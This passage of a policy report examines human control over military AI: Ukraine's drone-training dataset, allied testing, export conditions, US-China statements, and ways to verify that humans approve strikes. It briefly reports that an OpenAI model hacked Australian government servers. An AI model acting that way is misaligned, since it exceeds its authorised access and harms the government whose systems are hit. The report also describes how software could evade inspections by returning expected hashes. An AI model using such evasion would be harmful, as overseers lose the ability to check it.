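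Ukraine's AI training platform for drone technology holds more than five million labelled battlefield images. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the images' release to protect its troops, and British companies must work inside a secure system from which they cannot download the dataset (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). These conditions are precise, and Ukraine can enforce them by closing an account, but they protect the data and do not determine what a weapon trained on it may do.

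Human control will matter for some of the products. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source told Janes Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Britain also wants companies to develop technology that keeps working when communications are poor. This might only help a drone find its way home, but it could also let the drone finish an attack after losing contact with its operator.

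Both governments must still carry out legal reviews of any resulting weapons. Britain could add an earlier check by granting access to the data only on condition that the finished weapon has a working abort function or can attack only within a limited area.

Good data can improve human control, because software that mistakes fewer lorries for rocket launchers leaves its operator fewer errors to catch. The two governments list only military objects, such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Their lists may be incomplete, but software also needs many pictures of ambulances, tractors and lorries carrying pipes to learn to tell them from military objects. A dataset from a front line that most civilians have left may contain too few of these pictures, and an army should not assume that software trained on it will work in a busy city.

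### Sharing tests and legal reviews

Allies can save effort by testing weapons together, and they are more likely to find rare errors. Suppose a munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, and three countries consider that rate too high. If each runs 1,000 trials, the munition has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of passing any one country's tests without an error. If they pool the results, all three learn of an error found by any of them, and the chance that the munition passes all 3,000 trials without one falls to about 5%.

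Pooled trials must use the same version of the software and count errors in the same way. One country might record an error whenever the munition misidentifies a bus, while another records one only if the munition would also have fired. Pooling can also hide differences between places. A munition that passes 2,900 trials in a desert and 100 in a snowy town has met the target of 3,000, but the country that plans to use it in the town has learned very little about how it performs there.

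Allies can exchange test results more easily than legal conclusions. Britain and Australia must apply Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not joined, and the three countries intend to use their weapons in different ways. An American finding that a munition is lawful therefore cannot replace a British review. But British lawyers could use American measurements of the munition's error rate if they can see how the testers obtained them. The AUKUS governments have begun to align their certification arrangements, along with export controls and procurement, according to the United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II*.

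Secrecy limits this cooperation. A full report on a weapon's failures would show an enemy how to fool it, and manufacturers do not want competitors to see their software. Allies also commonly forbid each other to pass intelligence to a third country without permission. A government may therefore certify to its partner that a weapon passed its tests but share few details, leaving the partner to trust the results with little means of checking them.

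Ukraine's arrangement for training data suggests a partial solution. An ally could keep a secret set of test images on a secure system, let a partner run its software on them there, and return only the number and type of errors. Without seeing the images, the partner could not tune its software to pass, and the ally would not need to see the code. Both sides would have to keep repeated tests from gradually revealing the answers.

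### Conditions on arms sales

A government that exports weapons can require the buyer to accept limits on their use. When the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, Ukraine promised in writing not to use them in populated towns and to record where it fired them. A seller of loitering munitions could similarly require that an operator watch each attack, forbid the buyer from using the mode in which the weapon finds its own targets, or leave that mode out of the exported version.

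Arms sellers sometimes enforce their conditions of sale. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine, and Germany complied even though it badly wanted to send the ammunition. The refusal concerned Swiss neutrality, not human control, but it shows that a condition can bind a friendly government in wartime. This condition was easy to monitor because Germany had to ask before transferring the ammunition. A limit on autonomous use would be harder to monitor because a buyer can switch a munition to its autonomous mode without asking anyone.

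Technical limits are harder to ignore than promises. A munition could be designed not to arm without an operator's approval, and the seller could withhold updates if the buyer tampered with it. But buyers have good reason to distrust such locks, because a seller that can enforce human control this way might also disable the weapon during a political dispute. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum bars companies that supply AI to American forces from having similar power. Buyers can also turn to sellers that impose fewer conditions.

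American policy has loosened some of these controls. In February 2024 President Biden required governments receiving American weapons to give written assurances that they would obey the law of armed conflict. The assurances did not mention autonomy, but collecting them gave officials a chance to ask about it. President Trump cancelled the requirement a year later. The United States also exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from individual licences in 2024. The exemption makes joint AUKUS projects easier, but it also removes a review of each sale it covers.

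Buyers can also set conditions. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, observes that European governments had assumed American weapons would keep complying with the principles allies had agreed on. These governments could make compliance a condition of their contracts by requiring the test results and a demonstration that operators can stop the weapon.

### Whether cooperation among partners works

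Supporters of cooperation among partners can point out that a national rule cannot solve the problems that arise when partners combine one country's sensor with another's weapon, and that states may never agree on a treaty. Partners are also more willing to share the secret information that useful tests require.

Although NATO works by consensus, its 30 members, including the United States and Turkey, agreed in 2021 that military AI should be reliable, explainable and traceable. In September 2026, negotiators in Geneva removed these requirements from their text on autonomous weapons, reportedly under American and Russian pressure. The United States may be more willing to accept such requirements among allies than in a text that could become a treaty with its rivals. But the NATO version gives each ally so much freedom that agreeing to it required little of them.

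The European Union's 2021 law creating the European Defence Fund denies money to lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people. It makes an exception for early warning and defensive countermeasures. The European Commission screens proposals, so a body outside the project can refuse funding. The fund matters to industry, since its 2024 round supported 62 joint research and development projects, according to the law firm CMS. However, member states can still build such weapons with their own money, and because the law requires only the "possibility" of control, an operator who never exercises it might be enough.

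Critics argue that a group of partners settles on the standard of its least demanding member. This describes NATO's principles fairly well, because their wording suits both State A and State B. The European fund is an exception, because its members accepted a limit that several of them do not apply to all their own forces. This may be because a government that blocks NATO's wording loses nothing, whereas one that blocks the fund gives up money for its own companies. Rules attached to money, data or access to a shared network may therefore be stricter than general principles.

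These arrangements also leave out Russia and China. As with national rules, this matters less for testing requirements than for a rule that slows every strike. If all the allies adopt such a rule, they will not fall behind one another, but they may still be slower than the enemy. Their rules of engagement could require more human control where a few seconds make little difference, such as in attacks on parked vehicles, and less in missile defence.

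The dependence on the United States has become more visible since 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* notes that in July of that year the American AI Action Plan called on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI. ICDS argues that competition with China has led Washington to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy, while European governments still care more about safe and accountable use than about speed. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since Britain and Ukraine also want to move quickly, and the Pentagon's current directive still requires weapons to be reliable and auditable. But the United States has suspended its work on the Political Declaration, and the AI Partnership has apparently not announced a meeting for well over a year.

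Joint work on weapons has continued with much less disruption than talks on their responsible use. The AUKUS trials went on through 2026, and Britain reached its agreement with Ukraine without needing American leadership. Governments have an obvious reason to continue projects that give them better drones, whereas a forum on responsible use needs a host that considers it worthwhile. As a result, allied systems are becoming easier to connect, while talks about who may authorise their use have slowed.

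ICDS wants European allies to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States. Building their own models and data centres would take years, but they can set conditions for connecting weapons to their own networks much sooner. A European government could refuse to connect its sensors to a weapon until its own officers had seen the test results, tried the abort function under jamming, and confirmed that the weapon obeys labels requiring human approval. Such a refusal would affect American forces most where they depend on European radars, as they would in defending NATO's eastern border.

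## Agreements between rivals and how human control could be checked

A European government can ask for test results before it connects its radars to an ally's weapon. The United States and China would be unlikely to show each other such results, yet their ships and aircraft regularly meet in the western Pacific, and both countries are buying large numbers of uncrewed craft. So far their leaders have exchanged only brief statements about human control, which neither side can verify.

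### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, a commitment that doesn't prohibit any specific use. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, so there is good evidence that both governments accepted it.

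The US and China's Lima statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Two months before Lima, China had refused to endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI, which called for human control of "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, which may have made it easier for China to accept. When reporters asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether China had changed its position, he left them to "fill in the gaps", according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

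A false alarm in 1983 shows why the narrower wording matters. Soviet warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. If an AI system made the same mistake today and officers believed it, a human would still decide whether to launch, as the Lima sentence requires, but would base that decision on a false warning.

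Sullivan called the statement the first of its kind between the United States and China and a basic principle on which they could build, though he did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He had no assurance that the next administration would keep it. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum apparently cancelled the American rules on the subject, but the statement does not depend on them.

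### A dialogue and an incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. They confirmed the plan when Xi visited Washington in September, and added a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' accounts side by side. They match almost word for word, so diplomats had probably negotiated the text. The main difference is that the American version refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

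Neither commitment mentions weapons. The two countries had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. He wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would follow an alert. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning.

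On the second day of the visit, news broke of an incident that the AI channel might handle: an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers, Cory Alpert writes in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). A drone firing on a foreign ship would seem to be more a matter for the two countries' armed forces, which separately plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). That memorandum could be more useful for autonomous weapons than the AI channel.

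The dialogue was supposed to meet in November. Bessent announced its launch on 11 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but neither government appears to have published an account of a session by early December.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

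- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These three promises are different. A Phalanx gun that shoots down missiles in automatic mode would break the first if "involved" means approving each shot, but not the other two. The third would be kept even if a general ordered an invasion and thousands of drones then chose their own targets for a week, because a human was involved in launching the operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", and nobody has defined "major".

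No written statement released after the talks appears to include this agreement. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His remark is about the safety risks of AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Xinhua presents it as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

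Bessent was probably describing a real conversation, since a senior official would have little reason to invent one that China could deny. But the evidence for a shared commitment is much weaker than it was after Lima, when both governments put the same point in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

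### Why the promise is hard to check

Human approval is harder to check than a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph, because the approval is a step in a program. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle, sends a picture to its operator and waits. An engineer could change one setting so that it attacks without waiting whenever its software's confidence in a target reaches 90%. The drone would look the same, fly the same way and leave the same crater. The Harop drone can already operate with or without an operator's approval.

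Someone monitoring radio signals might notice that a drone attacked while its radio was silent. That would be weak evidence that the drone acted without human control, because a pilot may have approved the target before jamming cut the link, or may have controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

Inspectors could learn more from the software, but they would have to study how the drone recognises targets and when it will not fire, which would also teach them how to fool it. An army therefore has good reason to refuse an inspection even if it is keeping to the agreement, so a refusal would not show that it is cheating. The agreement also matters most during a war, when no army would let enemy inspectors in.

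### Records of who approved each strike

One proposal avoids inspectors by making armies keep records that they cannot secretly change later. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, suggested a version in 2013. It could work like this:

1. The control station saves a record of each strike, with the picture the operator saw, the time, the order and the name of the person who approved it.
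2. A computer turns the record, together with a secret random number, into a short code called a hash. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. Every day the army combines its hashes into one and sends that to its rival or to a neutral body.
4. After a disputed strike, the army hands over the record and the random number. The other side recomputes the hash and checks that it belongs to that day's code.

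The random number stops a rival from guessing likely times and places and testing whether the hash matches. The army can also combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one remains. It can then prove that one record belongs to a batch of 1,000 without disclosing the other 999. It has to reveal only about ten other hashes, because each round halves the number that remain.

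This would expose an army that invented an approval after killing the wrong people. It could also expose missing records. If 5% of strikes had no record and a rival asked about 50 strikes chosen at random, the rival would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of finding at least one without a record.

A party that wanted to cheat could falsify the record before sending the hash, for instance by having software press the button under an officer's name. The hash proves only that the record has not changed since it was sent. It does not prove that the record was true or that the officer looked at the picture before approving, a weakness measured in experiments on automation bias. The approval times would give some indication, since an officer who approved 300 strikes in an hour spent an average of 12 seconds on each.

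The technique is well established. Web browsers, for example, rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent security certificates. But no rival armies are publicly known to have exchanged such codes for their strikes. The last step is the most likely to fail, because an army must agree to hand over a record that may embarrass it. The Pentagon has not released its review of the Minab school strike, even to the American public.

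### Visits to control rooms

Inspectors could instead examine the places where people are supposed to control the weapons. They would check that the operator's screen has a working approval step, read the procedures, and count the operators and the weapons each one handles. They could also put an unannounced decoy in front of a drone during an exercise and see whether the drone waits for approval before attacking.

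Inspectors on such a visit would see if a control room had no way to refuse a strike, or had four operators for 200 drones that attack at the same time, but they would not see software that the army loads after they leave. Volkswagen did something similar with about 11 million diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

Inspectors could record a hash of the program they tested and later compare it with the hash of the program on a randomly chosen drone. But the drone computes its own hash, so an altered drone could return the expected one. Inspectors would need trusted equipment inside the weapon, and the owner might suspect that it was being used for spying. If engineers update the software every week, the inspected version would also soon be out of date.

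The closest precedent comes from nuclear arms control. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases up to 18 times a year. They counted the warheads on a missile under covers, so each side could prove the number without revealing the design. Covers would not work for software, because inspectors would need to check how the hidden part behaves. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty, which never included China, expired in February 2026.

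### Limits that outsiders can see

Another approach is to limit the weapon's physical features instead of checking whether a human controls it. If a treaty cut a loitering munition's maximum flight time from nine hours to half an hour at the same speed, the distance it could cover would fall by a factor of 18, and the area within reach by a factor of 18², or 324. The munition might still attack without human approval, but its commander would have a much better idea of what it could hit.

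States have often agreed on limits of this sort. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles that could fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 of them under inspection. The United States later accused Russia of cheating by making a banned missile look legal. It said Russia had tested the missile at a forbidden range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and then at a shorter range from a mobile one. Russia denied breaking the treaty, and the United States left it in 2019.

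Limits on numbers are easy to check for large aircraft parked at an airfield, but not for small drones in a warehouse. Limits on flight time are also hard to check, since a longer flight may need only a bigger battery. Limits on types of target are harder still, although a weapon's sensor offers a clue. A Harpy that detects only radar signals cannot search for people, whereas a drone with a camera might attack either tanks or soldiers.

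Together, these methods would make cheating take more work. An army would have to forge approvals as the strikes happened, keep a second version of its software ready and stay within the visible limits. More people would know about the deception, and the risk that one of them might talk is some deterrent in a country with a free press, but much less of one elsewhere.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

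Rivals can also reduce the danger without proving anything about how their weapons work internally. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In 1972 the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and requires several days' notice of exercises that endanger shipping. The agreement does not limit the number of ships or their weapons.

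The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain can see where another ship's guns are pointing. Each navy could also retaliate in kind if the other ignored the rules. Officers met every year, mostly out of public view, to review the incidents. Serious incidents became rarer, although relations between the two countries were also improving at the time. The agreement could not stop a deliberate provocation, and in 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

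In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could require armed drones to keep a minimum distance from the other side's ships, or require craft to signal whether they have a crew. A captain could see or hear whether a drone complied, regardless of whether a person or software was steering it. Such an agreement would restrict what a drone could do without human control, though it would not establish that a human was in control. This fits CNAS's argument that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology.

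Uncrewed craft have already caused trouble between China and the United States. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. The seizure was probably less risky because nobody was aboard, but the lack of a crew may also tempt commanders to treat such craft more roughly than they would a crewed ship.

A communication channel would help with accidents that rules fail to prevent. Suppose an American drone loses its link and heads for a Chinese destroyer. If American officers can call at once and explain that the drone is unarmed, the destroyer's captain has a reason to hold fire. This works only if someone on the Chinese side answers, can reach the captain and is willing to believe the caller. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from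 his American counterpart. China had suspended talks on maritime safety in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It let them resume in 2024.

Rivals can easily lose a communication channel during a crisis if they use it only in crises. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the United States and China to make a habit of talking beforehand. American and Soviet officers developed that habit through their yearly naval meetings. The US-China AI dialogue could build the same habit if it included military officers and met regularly, whatever the state of trade relations.

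### Whether each side gains by removing the human

Bessent maintained that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on military decisions. Sceptics doubt this because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. The invented scores below show how an army values each outcome, with higher scores being better. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | The rival keeps human approval | The rival removes it |
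|---|---|---|
| The army keeps human approval | 3 | 1 |
| The army removes it | 4 | 2 |

Each army gains a point by removing human approval, whatever its rival does. Both therefore remove it and end up with two points each, instead of the three they would have had if both had kept it. A promise alone does not help, because each side still gains by breaking it and neither can see whether the other has.

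A weapon nobody can predict also endangers its owner. After the Patriot accidents, the US Air Force insisted on authorising every shot, although this weakened the defence against missiles. A mistaken shot might also start a war. In a wargame that the think tank RAND described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. If one side's drone misclassifies a turn by the other side as an attack and fires, and the other side's drones fire back within a second, the commanders will learn of the battle only after it has begun.

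Suppose such accidents lower an army's score by 1.5 points whenever it removes the human. Removing the human then scores 2.5 instead of 4, or 0.5 instead of 2. Keeping the human is now better in both columns, even if the rival cheats, so neither side needs to inspect the other.

Nuclear weapons come closest to this case. A false launch would be catastrophic for the country that made it, and that country would lose comparatively little by allowing a few minutes for human thought. Joe Wang, a former American official, told Breaking Defense before the pledge that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. That makes the Lima statement more believable, but it also means the statement required little of either government.

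For attack drones, by contrast, the gain is large if autonomous guidance makes them several times more likely to hit, as Bondar estimated for Ukraine. Much of the harm from mistakes also falls on people outside the army. If two-thirds of the 1.5 points represent harm to foreign civilians, an army that ignores this harm counts only 0.5 points and again benefits from removing the human. Self-interest therefore protects an army's own troops better than it protects a farm worker in a lorry, and it works only if commanders recognise how unreliable their weapons are, which the Patriot crews did not.

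The case for an agreement looks stronger for peacetime patrols. There is almost nothing to gain from letting a drone that shadows a foreign destroyer fire without permission, and a mistaken shot could start a war that neither government wants. The United States and China could agree to keep weapons off uncrewed craft on such patrols, and each side's sailors could at least partly check this by looking at the other's craft.
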